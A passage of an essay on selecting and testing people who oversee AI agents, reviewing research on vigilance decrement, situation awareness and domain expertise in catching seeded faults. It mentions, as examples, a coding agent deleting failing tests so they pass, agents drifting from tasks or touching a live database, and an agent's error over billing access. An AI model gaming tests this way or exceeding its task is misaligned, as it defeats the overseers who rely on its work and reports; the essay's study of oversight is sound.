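A drone keeps flying while its operator attends to another one, but an agent that has finished or is waiting for approval usually does nothing. For approvals and audits, neglecting an agent for ten minutes therefore mostly just delays the work. The overseer can work through a queue, and the hard part is remembering what each agent was supposed to do. Watching several agents live is more like SynWin, because any of them may do harm while the overseer is looking elsewhere. Multitasking tests are therefore most likely to be useful for selecting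 people who watch live. Even for them, the resemblance is limited, because a person can read SynWin's gauge at a glance, while noticing that an agent has drifted from its task can take minutes of reading.

A work sample could measure the ability directly. Candidates could watch three recorded runs side by side, some with seeded faults, and stop any that go wrong. The tester should score each run separately, so that a quick response on one doesn't offset a serious failure on another. This would be more informative than asking candidates about experience that might help, such as playing video games, because people can guess which answer the employer wants.

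Candidates' scores when overseeing three runs at once are a better basis for hiring than how little their performance drops between one run and three, since the three-run score measures what the employer needs. Calculating the drop also means subtracting one score from another, which causes the same problem as it does in attention tests. If each score has a reliability of .70 and the two correlate .60, the difference between them has a reliability of only .25.

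The average drop across all candidates is much more reliable than any one person's, and the employer can use it to decide how many agents each overseer should have. If nearly everyone misses far more faults with three agents than with one, the employer should assign fewer agents to each overseer, because no selection test will solve the problem.

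## Sustained attention over long watches

Giving each overseer fewer agents can leave them with too little to do. Someone who watches a single agent overnight may go for hours without seeing a fault, but still has to recognise one if it occurs at four in the morning. Psychologists call the ability to keep looking for rare signals vigilance. They began to study it in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but they missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on.

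The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed signals during long watches. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes the test he built. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in steps of 0.3 inches, one every second, and the person watching had to press a key when it occasionally jumped 0.6 inches. People detected fewer of the double jumps over two hours, and the decline was steepest in the first half-hour. This fall in detection of rare signals during a watch is called the vigilance decrement. In later studies, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15, so a person on a four-hour watch spends most of it at the lower detection rate.

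### Why attention fades

People can miss more signals as a watch goes on without seeing less. False alarms often fall too, which suggests that people raise their decision threshold as they learn how rare the signals are. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review written with tank crews in mind, concludes that sensitivity falls mainly on very demanding tasks. Newer experiments also measure lapses separately, which are moments when the person isn't attending at all. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the threshold rose, sensitivity fell and lapses became more frequent over time. Later studies with the same method found reliable changes only in the threshold and the lapses.

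The size of the decrement depends heavily on the task. One of the strongest influences is the event rate, the number of items per minute that a person has to inspect, whether or not they contain a signal. At a faster rate, people miss more signals and their performance declines more steeply, even if the share of items containing a signal stays the same. Irregular timing also worsens performance, because people can't rest between items.

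Attention is also usually harder to sustain when the task relies on memory, especially at a fast event rate. In a simultaneous task, everything needed to spot the signal is on the screen, such as two lines that should be the same length. In a successive task, the person has to compare what is on the screen with a standard held in memory. Catching Claude's error over billing access was a successive task, but displaying the user's request beside the command would have made it simultaneous.

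Practice can remove the decline in detection over a watch when the signal always looks the same. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people practised for several hundred trials until they spotted the target automatically, and their performance then stayed steady throughout the watch. Overseers of AI agents can't expect the same benefit, because each fault may look completely different from the one before.

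Psychologists disagree about why performance declines during long watches. Overload theories hold that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. This is consistent with findings that people rate vigilance tasks as demanding and frustrating, and that performance often declines more on harder tasks. Underload theories hold that watching is too dull to keep people's attention, so they carry on mechanically while thinking about something else.

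In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025), 310 students spent ten minutes pressing a key for every digit except 3, and were asked from time to time whether their minds were on the task. Accuracy fell by about 7% and reported mind-wandering rose by 26%. Students whose accuracy fell faster also tended to report a faster rise in mind-wandering (the two rates of change correlated at −.48). This correlation doesn't show whether mind-wandering or depleted mental resources caused the decline in accuracy, because people whose resources are depleted might also start daydreaming.

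Other theories combine the two ideas. In one, people's resources stay constant, but they gradually lose control over them and more go to daydreams. In another, people unconsciously weigh the value of continuing against that of doing something else. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards during a watch briefly improve performance, which would be surprising if people had simply run out of resources.

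The theories matter to employers because they imply opposite remedies. If watching exhausts people, they need less to do, and if it bores them, they need more. In one experiment, performance declined markedly under low and high mental load but not in between, although later studies haven't always reproduced this result.

Laboratory conditions may also cause some of the decrement. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that it arises because experimenters force people to keep watching, and the evidence from real jobs is mixed. In a study described by See, researchers inserted simulated aircraft into the live radar picture at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, and operators' performance declined with time only on the shift from midnight to 7 a.m. In another study, 42 professional camera operators watched 90 minutes of footage from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration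 in the first half-hour and 60% in the second. However, Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which the sensitivity of people inspecting mammograms did not fall with time.

### Looking for people who resist it

People differ a great deal in how well they keep watch. Thackray and Touchstone (1980), in *An Exploratory Investigation of Various Assessment Instruments*, describe Mackworth's finding that participants who detected 92% of signals in the first hour averaged 87% over the next three, while those who began at 70% fell below 50%. Such differences persist from one session to the next and also carry over between tasks, but mainly when the tasks are similar in type and difficulty.

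Predicting who will do well has been much harder. In *Selection For Vigilance Assignments*, Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2011) reviewed attempts to select people by sensory acuity, aptitude, sex, age or personality alone, and judged them ineffective.

One of the largest attempts to predict performance on a watch was Waag's 1971 dissertation, in which 478 people completed 67 measures and a simple monitoring task. Nineteen measures correlated with the number of signals detected, but none explained more than 4% of the variation. The best combination of 12 had a validity of .40. That figure is too high because Waag chose the 12 using the same people's results. Even if all 67 measures were useless and unrelated to each other, picking the best 12 in a sample of that size would give a validity of about .30 on average.

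Thackray and Touchstone's own study, for the FAA, used a task much closer to overseeing automation. They simulated a kind of highly automated radar system that didn't yet exist. For two hours, 45 people with no experience of air traffic control watched aircraft cross a screen and looked for altitudes outside a permitted range. Ten such altitudes appeared in each half-hour, 40 in all. Because 78% of the participants missed at most one, the researchers measured how quickly people responded. They then compared the ten people who slowed down most, by 8.1 seconds on average, with the ten at the other extreme, who became 2.6 seconds faster.

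The two groups differed on 6 of 28 measures. The researchers used a test of significance so lenient that about three of 28 useless measures would pass it by chance. Two of the six, heart-rate variability and ratings of monotony, came from the watch itself, so an employer couldn't have used them to choose people for it. A third, a taste for new experiences, was higher in the group that held up better, which Thackray and Touchstone thought was probably a coincidence. The other three were impulsivity, growing unevenness on a 40-minute reaction test, and missed targets on a search test. Across all 45 people, these correlated only .14 to .27 with slowing down.

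The search test predicted overall speed better. Participants had ten seconds to scan a grid of 112 letters, nearly all T's, for a single I. Missed I's correlated .36 with slow responses on the radar task, and false alarms correlated .42. These correlations make sense because both tasks involve scanning a crowded display for something slightly wrong. But with 45 participants, neither correlation is precise.

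*Cognitive Predictors of Vigilance* (1993) reports three studies that also point to visual search as a predictor. Speed and accuracy on searches that required deliberate effort predicted sensitivity on three of four successive tasks, but on only one of four simultaneous tasks. Few measures predicted how much people's performance declined, possibly for statistical reasons. Decline, like the subtraction scores on attention tests, is hard to measure reliably. Employers also have little reason to select people on how little they decline, because someone who falls from 90% to 80% is still a better watcher than someone who stays at 60%.

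Researchers in this field have studied extraversion longer than any other personality trait. Several early studies found that performance declined mainly among extraverts. See concludes that introverts detect more overall but are no better at sustaining their performance. In the FAA study, the people who slowed down most and those who slowed down least had almost the same extraversion scores (13.8 and 14.3). See suggests that introverts who attend to detail and feel in control of their lives may make the best sentries, but also warns that screening methods are at an early stage, and the warning deserves more weight.

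### A short watch as a work sample

Reinerman-Jones and colleagues propose combining several kinds of measures, chosen according to a theory of what the task demands. They measured blood flow in the brain and people's mental state with a short set of demanding tasks, and used the results to predict performance on a later watch.

*Diagnostic Methods for Predicting Performance Impairment During a Sustained Attention Task* (Matthews, Warm and Washburn, 2005) reports a study of 187 students. The students first did a line-length judgment task, a memory task and a target-tracking task for two minutes each, while an ultrasound headset measured blood flow on each side of the brain. They then filled in a questionnaire about their energy, motivation and concentration, which together make up task engagement. Finally, they spent 40 minutes watching a display like those used in air traffic control.

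Engagement after the short tasks correlated .29 with the share of signals detected in the last ten minutes. Blood flow correlated .20 on the left side and .16 on the right. Combining these with other measures raised the correlation to .43, or about .36 after a standard adjustment for overfitting. The time of day and the student's sex accounted for more than a third of the variation that this combination explained. An employer would learn little from the headset that a cheaper questionnaire couldn't provide.

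A better approach is to give candidates a short watch. Vigilant Warrior, a test battery developed with US Army funding, includes a 12-minute watch that produces the same kind of decline as a long one. Pairs of letters, drawn from D, O and a backward D, flash rapidly against a confusing background. The signal is any matching pair in the simultaneous version and two O's in the successive version.

In *Vigilant Warrior™*, Weldon and Shingledecker (2009) tested the battery on 462 people, who then monitored a simulated battlefield map for an hour. Every second, the map briefly showed a tank with two gun barrels. Some participants did a simultaneous task, in which they reported tanks whose barrels differed in length. The others did one of three successive tasks, in which they reported tanks whose barrels were both longer than a remembered standard. The researchers scored each participant's average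 sensitivity over the hour.

The table shows how well the battery predicted this score as they added each kind of test.

| Tests included | Validity, simultaneous task (110 people) | Validity, successive tasks (352 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Two short ability tests | .29 | .41 |
| Plus the 12-minute watch | .53 | .55 |
| Plus engagement after the short watch | .57 | .56 |

The published figure of .62 for the successive tasks partly reflects differences in difficulty between the three versions, rather than differences between the people taking them. The right-hand column removes this effect. In a later journal report, *Predicting battlefield vigilance*, Matthews, Warm and colleagues (2014) state that the battery explained between 24% and 44% of the variation, depending on the version of the task, whereas standard tests usually explain less than 10%.

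These are high validities, and most of the improvement over ability tests came from the short watch. If an employer hired the top 20% of candidates, a validity of .55 would raise average performance by 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 to 0.57 for the ability tests alone. Personality was unrelated to performance. Ability mattered more than older research suggests, particularly when people had to compare what they saw with a remembered standard.

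The figures would probably be lower in a real job. Participants took the battery and did the hour-long watch back to back, so anyone who was tired or unmotivated that day would have done badly on both. Both watches also required quick judgments about simple shapes. One of the two researchers worked for the company developing the battery.

The engagement questionnaire has its own problems as a hiring test. It added little once the researchers had the short-watch scores, and job applicants can easily guess that they should say they were engaged. Engagement also changes from day to day. Matthews, Warm and Smith (2017), in *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources*, studied 204 people, 96 of whom had a cold when they returned for a second session. The cold reduced both engagement and detection, and the drop in engagement statistically accounted for the whole effect on detection. The questionnaire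 may be more useful for deciding whether someone is fit for a particular shift than for deciding whom to hire.

Airports also use a kind of work sample to test applicants. *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT*, by Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, describes the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, which shows 256 X-ray images of bags, half of them containing a gun or a knife. The weapons may be rotated, partly covered or surrounded by clutter. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* reports that many European airports give applicants tests of this type.

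CASRA (2020), which supplies the test, states that screeners selected with it do better on the job than screeners who did not have to take it. This is encouraging, but it is a supplier's claim, and the difference could partly reflect other changes in recruitment or training. *XRIndex*, a questionnaire about attention to detail, explained at most 7% of the variation in how well people detected threats in X-ray images, equivalent to a correlation of about .26. Neither test measures how long a person can keep looking, so they are most relevant to jobs where each item is difficult and turns at the screen are short.

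### Long watches and short reviews

Watching an agent live for hours when it seldom goes wrong is the oversight job most like Mackworth's task. An employer filling this job could test candidates with a short, fast-paced watch built from recorded agent runs with many seeded faults. The test should require the same kind of comparison as the job, so if overseers have to remember what the user asked for, candidates should have to as well.

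Even so, changing the job may help more than selecting the right people for it. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* describes a simulation of monitoring a computer network for attacks. On the dynamic version of the task, 24 of 25 participants got worse with time. On the static version, all but one improved. The design of the task almost entirely determined whether people got better or worse. Selection also doesn't eliminate the decline, since even Mackworth's best watchers lost a few percentage points. Shorter turns, or software that calls the overseer when something looks wrong, would help all overseers, including those already hired.

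Approving an agent's actions one by one falls somewhere in between. The drop in refusals during Anthropic's trial with dangerous commands looks like a vigilance decrement. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the trial can't show whether some testers resisted the decrement. To find people who do, an employer would have to plant many faults throughout a long session and score candidates on all of them, because a five-minute test would mostly measure how careful people are at the start.

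Vigilance research is least useful for auditing finished work. Auditors can choose when to begin, reread confusing passages and stop when they are tired. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rest breaks and control over the pace both help people stay attentive. An auditor who reviews agents' reports for ten minutes at a time may still miss a great deal, but probably for reasons other than fading attention. The fruit-fly scientists, for example, initially accepted an agent's figures before going through its steps.

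## Situation awareness

An overseer can stay alert for a whole watch and still misunderstand what the agent is doing. Someone supervising a coding agent might see the tests start to pass without realising that the agent had deleted the ones that failed. This person lacks what psychologists call situation awareness and air traffic controllers call "the picture". Gaube and colleagues count it among the five things that make an overseer capable of intervening. The most widely used definition, by the researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening in a changing situation, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. The overseer in the example perceived that the tests were passing but didn't understand why, and so wouldn't anticipate that broken code was about to go live.

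### An explanation or a label?

Situation awareness can easily become a circular explanation. If investigators infer from a near miss between two aircraft that a controller had lost situation awareness, they can't then use that loss to explain the near miss. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that the researchers Sarter and Woods called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". For employers, likewise, an awareness score that only restates how well someone did in a simulation adds nothing to the simulation score.

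Researchers can test the objection by measuring awareness separately and checking how closely it correlates with performance. Endsley synthesized such studies in 2019, but Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) argued in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that the synthesis selected results by their statistical significance, which makes a relation look stronger than it is. A later meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of .26, though individual results could plausibly range from −.15 to .60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies, describes the relation as moderate.

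Situation awareness and performance correlate at only .26, which suggests they are different things, because two measures of the same thing should correlate much more strongly, even if the measures are unreliable. The weak correlation also makes it hard to argue that awareness is the main reason some people do a job better than others.

### Two ways to measure it

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people can remember. Researchers first work out with experts what a person doing the job needs to know. They then run a simulation, freeze it at a moment the person can't predict, and blank the screens. The person answers questions about the situation, and the simulation resumes. The score is the share of answers that match a record of what was happening.

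The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed, leaves the simulation running and the display visible. A phone rings or a prompt appears, and the person accepts it when they have a moment. The delay before they accept serves as a measure of workload. The tester then asks a question, and the main score is how quickly the person answers correctly, because someone with a good grasp of the situation either knows the answer or knows where to look. For example, a controller doesn't have to memorise an aircraft's call sign if they can find it at a glance.

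The questions also tend to differ in form. Strybel, Vu and colleagues, in *Assessing the Situation Awareness of Pilots Engaged in Self Spacing*, explain that SAGAT might ask for an aircraft's altitude, while SPAM would ask which of two aircraft is higher. For a person supervising an agent that is repairing an online shop's checkout page, the questions might look like this:

| Level | From memory, with the screen hidden (SAGAT) | With the screen visible, timed (SPAM) |
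|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which files has the agent changed? | Which did the agent change more recently, the checkout code or the tests? |
| Understanding | Why did the tests start to pass? | Do the tests now check more than they did at the start, or less? |
| Anticipating | What will the agent do after the tests pass? | Will the next command change the test database or the live one? |

SPAM seems to suit this job better, since overseers can normally scroll back through an agent's log. But an air traffic controller finds most answers with a glance at the radar, whereas an overseer may have to read several screens of text, so response time would partly measure reading speed. To limit this, a tester could ask only questions that the person can answer from what is already on the screen.

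SPAM also wastes data, because researchers usually time only the correct answers. *Assessing the Efficacy of Situation Awareness Probe Questions for Predicting Air-Traffic-Management Performance* (Miles, Vu and colleagues, 2013) reports that 71 students on a radar course answered 71% of the questions correctly. The researchers had to leave 32 of the students out of their main analysis because each lacked a usable answer to at least one kind of question. The paper also describes an earlier study in which questions sorted by subject, such as possible conflicts between aircraft, predicted controllers' performance better than questions sorted by level of processing or by past, present and future. A tester writing questions for overseers should therefore probably start from what could go wrong in the run and worry less about covering every level equally.

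### What it adds to a test battery

The most direct test of whether situation awareness helps to select people is Durso, Bleckley and Dattel's *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?* (2006). They first tried to predict three measures of performance on Air Traffic Scenarios, the simulated-traffic test from the FAA's AT-SAT battery, using a large set of other predictors, including intelligence, working memory, spatial memory, cognitive style and personality. They then checked whether adding situation awareness improved the prediction.

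Situation awareness improved the prediction of performance beyond the cognitive tests when the researchers measured it with SPAM, which asks questions while the task is running. When they asked the same questions off-line, the answers explained no additional variance in two of the three performance measures and only 2% more in the third. If the other tests already explained 40% of the variance, a further 2% would raise validity from about .63 to .65. The off-line answers correlated with the cognitive tests more often than the SPAM answers did, so the tests probably captured much of what the off-line questions measured.

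The SPAM result is evidence that awareness involves something ordinary ability tests don't measure, but it is weaker evidence for using SPAM in hiring. People who find the traffic easy have more attention left for questions, so a quick answer may partly reflect how well they are already doing. Air Traffic Scenarios is also itself a hiring test. An employer that gives candidates a simulation already has their scores on it, and needs to know whether their answers to SPAM questions would improve a forecast of job performance. Durso, Bleckley and Dattel didn't examine that.

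### Focusing on the present at the expense of the future

An earlier study suggests that awareness may not be a single quality that people have more or less of. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, had 12 air traffic control instructors, who averaged almost 19 years in air traffic control, direct simulated traffic between airports. In the SAGAT and SPAM sessions, each answered three questions about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and three about the future, such as whether two aircraft would get in each other's way. After each half-hour session, an expert measured efficiency by counting the actions the controller still had to take to get every aircraft safely out of the area, with a lower count meaning more efficient work.

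In the SAGAT session, controllers who correctly answered more questions about the future left fewer actions undone, but those who correctly answered more questions about the present left more undone. The four controllers who did well only on the present left an average of 24 actions undone, compared with 8 for the two who did well only on the future. Scores on the two kinds of question, together with a rating of effort, explained 74% of the variance in the number of actions left undone, after adjustment for the small sample. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers who concentrate on the present may pay less attention to what comes next.

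With 12 people, the result is only suggestive. The researchers also included a measure in their equations if a useless one had up to a 15% chance of doing as well, and one unusual person can greatly change the average for a group of four or two. But the result gives testers a reason to score questions about the present and the future separately, since a combined score could hide opposite effects.

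The study's findings on error detection may matter more for overseers. In two further sessions, the researchers planted errors, such as a pilot reading back an instruction incorrectly or a colleague entering the wrong route. They scored four errors in each session, and these very experienced controllers caught only about half. None of the awareness measures predicted how many errors a controller caught when working alone. When controllers worked with an assistant, those who had answered more SAGAT questions about the present tended to catch more errors. So did those who had taken longer to pick up the phone in the SPAM session, perhaps because they were reluctant to look away from the traffic.

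The focus that was associated with inefficient control may therefore help people catch mistakes. The evidence is thin, since four errors are too few for a reliable score. Still, an error is usually visible when it happens, even if the harm comes later. An overseer who approves single commands may mainly need to see exactly what is on the screen, while one who watches live also has to anticipate which steps can't be undone.

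### The Dutch job samples

Air Traffic Control the Netherlands considered poor situation awareness one of the main reasons its trainees failed. *Procedural Control in ATC Selection Tests to Predict Situational Awareness* (Oprins, Geven and colleagues, 2007) describes two work samples the organisation built to test for it. In the first, called Grading, candidates learn the rules at home, pass a check on them and do a practice exercise. They then spend 45 minutes directing 14 aircraft by radio without radar. They have only a clock, a map and paper strips with flight details, so they have to picture the traffic in their heads. An assessor counts safety violations and rates qualities such as planning, decisiveness and "mental picture". About half a year into training, those who are hired take the second work sample, which lasts five weeks and uses a basic simulator.

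Final scores on the two correlated .50 among the 77 people who took both. Only 56% of candidates had passed Grading, so the correlation among all candidates would probably be higher. This is a good result for a half-day test, but both were simulations without radar, and the correlation doesn't show that either predicts success with live traffic.

The evidence on situation awareness is weaker. In the second sample in Grading, the "mental picture" rating correlated only .24 with the final score, compared with .50 for decisiveness and .45 for attention management. The ratings also rose and fell together so closely that a statistical analysis found only one underlying quality, which Oprins and colleagues call air traffic control performance. They still conclude that the work samples measure situation awareness sufficiently, partly because the ratings they consider most related to it best separated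 those who passed from those who failed. A more cautious reading is that an assessor watching someone direct traffic can't easily separate the person's awareness from how well they are doing. The tests may be good work samples, but they are still open to the objection that situation awareness is a label for performance.

### Can employers test it in novices?

To use awareness in hiring, an employer would need to measure it in people who don't yet know the job. In *How Personality, Intelligence, and Working Memory Predict Situation Awareness and Flight Performance*, Dattel, Babin and colleagues tested whether awareness in an unfamiliar task carries over to a familiar one. They asked 43 pilots six SPAM questions during a 15-minute simulated flight. The pilots also played Letter Factory, the sorting game from AT-SAT, which froze occasionally so they could answer questions such as which letter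 was closest to the bottom of the screen.

Pilots who answered more questions correctly in Letter Factory also tended to answer more correctly in flight, after allowing for intelligence, working memory and personality. Higher fluid intelligence, higher agreeableness and lower openness to experience also predicted awareness in flight. Pilots with better awareness deviated less from their assigned speed (a correlation of −.55) and heading (−.36), but not significantly less from their altitude.

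These results are too fragile to guide hiring. The published statistics imply that the main analysis used eight predictors and only 34 pilots. Openness had almost no correlation with awareness on its own (.006) and mattered only after adjustment for the other measures, which often happens by chance in small samples. The awareness score was also crude. Pilots answered an average of 3.9 out of six questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If every pilot had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.2. Many of the apparent differences in awareness may therefore be due to chance.

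Research on chess players raises a different doubt about testing beginners. Durso and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which questions about the current position distinguished novices from better players, but only questions about the future of the game distinguished intermediate players from masters. If the same is true of overseers, the kind of awareness that sets the best ones apart may develop only with experience. A test of beginners would then mostly measure how quickly they had learned the task, which an employer can measure more simply by counting the faults they catch.

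### When the questions change performance

Asking people about a situation can also change how they handle it. *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 psychology students who had never directed air traffic. After some training, they managed a simulated sector for 16 minutes. A control group was asked no questions, while a researcher phoned the other four groups every two minutes with three questions. Three of these groups were each asked only one kind of question, about perceiving the situation, understanding it or anticipating what would happen next, and the fourth was asked all three kinds.

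Even as beginners, the students answered 87% of the questions correctly over the whole experiment. But the control group let the fewest aircraft come too close together, and the group asked about the future let the most. Questions about the future also took longest to answer, so those students were probably working on an answer when they should have been directing traffic. In another 16-minute session, every group heard all three kinds of question, and the groups no longer differed reliably in how many conflicts they had. Questions about the future had not taught students to anticipate better, and the group that had practiced with them still took longer to answer.

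Three questions every two minutes is a lot for a beginner, and each group had only about ten people. Other evidence on SPAM is mixed. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports Endsley's count that 6 of 15 studies found worse performance or higher workload with SPAM, and none of 11 did with SAGAT. Endsley developed SAGAT, so an independent count would be useful. But Strybel and colleagues also found that 13 pilots held their speed less steadily when they answered questions in flight than when the simulation paused for the questions.

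Questions asked during a test can also alert an overseer to a fault. Someone who hears "Will the next command change the test database or the live one?" will look at the command more carefully than they otherwise would. A tester should therefore measure how many seeded faults a person catches in runs without questions, or ask the questions only after the person has caught or missed the fault.

### A way to explain missed faults

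Situation awareness is more useful as a secondary criterion than as a predictor. SAGAT has a good record of detecting differences between conditions, such as two display designs. In Endsley's analysis of 152 studies, it detected an expected difference about 85% of the time, compared with 64% for SPAM. Ranking individual candidates requires a reliable score for each person, and the evidence of such reliability is poor. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a study of nursing students in which the reliability of SAGAT scores ranged from .37 to .72, and found no reliability figures for questions asked during a task.

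An awareness score cannot replace the count of faults caught, since an overseer who understands exactly what an agent is doing may still fail to stop it. The score is useful for explaining why faults got through. Suppose three overseers let a coding agent delete failing tests. One may not have seen the deletion. Another may have seen it but assumed the tests were out of date because they didn't know the software well enough. The third may have understood the problem but wrongly expected the agent to restore the tests before it finished. All three would get the same score on a seeded-fault test, but the employer could ask them a few questions after the run to learn who might benefit from a clearer display and who needs to learn more about the code or the agent.

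## Domain knowledge and experience with AI agents

Employers will probably want overseers who know the subject and have used AI agents a lot. Studies of people supervising current agents give some support for preferring subject knowledge, but almost none for preferring experience with agents. These studies resemble the job much more closely than research on radar screens or X-ray images does, but most are small, and the largest didn't measure whether anyone caught a fault.

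### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run their own examples or ask the agent questions. They had to run automated checks before handing in each task. The instructions warned that code could pass these checks and still be wrong.

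The researchers decided in advance what the agent would produce. Each participant had two tasks in each of three conditions. The table illustrates the conditions using a task to add up the charges on members' accounts.

| Condition | What the agent's code does | Automated checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Subtracts refunds from the member's total | Pass |
| Silent defect | Ignores refunds | Pass |
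| Blatant defect | Returns an empty result | Fail, with a comment that points to the problem |

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, and self-rated Python skill correlated .34 with the share fixed. But only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so the beginner and advanced percentages are each based on about a dozen defects. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to .60.

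Each person's score was also very rough because it depended on only two silent defects. Under the earlier assumptions, which give a ten-fault test a reliability of .50, a two-fault test has a reliability of about .17. Skill may therefore matter more than the correlation of .34 suggests. But correcting for the unreliability would raise the correlation to more than .80, which is hard to believe and mainly shows that the sample is too small to settle much.

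People who often delegated long tasks to an agent were not detectably better at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. The published statistics imply a correlation of at most about .12 in either direction, although with only 36 people a true correlation of .4 remains possible. The Decoder reported that long-time users of Claude Code approve more automatically and interrupt more often, but these habits don't necessarily make them better at finding faults.

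Which defect participants had to fix mattered at least as much as their skill. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Most people know what a refund should do to a bill, but few may think to check whether a class that ends at ten clashes with one that starts at ten. An employer that compares candidates on only a few defects should therefore give everyone the same ones.

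A larger study found no advantage for skilled programmers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by an AI. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with above 2 for the two hypothetical overseers described earlier. Programming experience, Python skill, practice at writing assertions and use of AI models all failed to predict accuracy.

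The two studies may disagree because they gave people different tasks. Kaufman and colleagues used an online survey in which people spent about two minutes on each question. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had a coding tool to try out their own examples, and skilled programmers may be better at inventing useful ones. Overall accuracy could also hide a greater willingness to reject assertions, if skilled programmers caught more faulty ones but also rejected more sound ones.

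Other subjects offer a little more evidence that knowledge helps. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people took a test with an AI assistant. Experts mostly used it to check their own answers and were more likely than other users to recognise and ignore its false statements.

But even experts miss many faults. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a system of three AI agents that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in the ratings, and experts in the field caught 44% of them while disputing 10% of the sound ratings (d′ of about 1.1). They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. They also seldom acted on what they had noticed. Experts revised their own rating in 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% without one.

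### Choosing the right check

Most people who missed a silent defect had made some effort to check the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did more than run the required checks. But in 23 tasks they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

In 40 tasks, participants tested for a specific potential problem with the requirements. The tests produced evidence of the defect in 35 of these tasks, and participants recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. In the other 31 tasks, they fixed only two defects. Most of the failures therefore began with the choice of what to test.

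The billing task shows why choosing what to test is hard. Someone could reasonably test a cancelled charge and learn nothing about refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposes the defect immediately, because the total should be zero. Thinking of this test requires understanding the task, but not every line of the agent's code.

An employer could test this ability directly by having candidates read a short task description and choose the one example they would run first. Scoring would be objective, since an example either exposes the hidden defect or doesn't. Each question would take only a minute or two. It is still unknown whether the scores would predict how many faults people catch at work.

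Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, but catching a fault seems to take longer even without repairs. Participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues had nothing to repair, yet they took an average of 123 seconds when they spotted an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Employers shouldn't hire people for slowness alone, since a person may also be slow because they are confused.

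Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. In between, they learned the results of the first three. Everyone received this feedback, however, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Seeing a blatant defect may also have made people briefly more careful. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a sound task came in between. The first figure comes from only 12 people and the second from six, and they didn't all face the same defects. Across all tasks, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a blatant one in that round. If the brief effect is real, the order of items could change a candidate's score, so a tester should use the same order for everyone.

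### Confidence and missed faults

People who miss a fault usually feel confident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) in which they left a silent defect in the code. Their average confidence was less than 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect. Kaufman and colleagues found average confidence of about 4 out of 5 for both right and wrong judgments.

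Explanations can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. For most of the assertions, Kaufman and colleagues added a comment describing what the assertion did. Even accurate comments didn't improve judgments. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with an accurate comment and more confident than with no comment. Similarly, in the Microsoft study of recorded agent runs, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer interface raised confidence without meaningfully improving accuracy.

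Asking people how thoroughly they checked is somewhat more useful. Sixteen participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But participants who generally rated themselves higher didn't check more than those who rated themselves lower. An employer could use the ratings to choose which of an overseer's reviews to recheck, but not to choose between applicants.

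The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished caught defects from missed ones, so employers have no reason yet to put sensors on their overseers.

### Expertise in 400,000 Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much larger sample of about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session's transcript and rated the user's expertise at that particular task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it breaks one.

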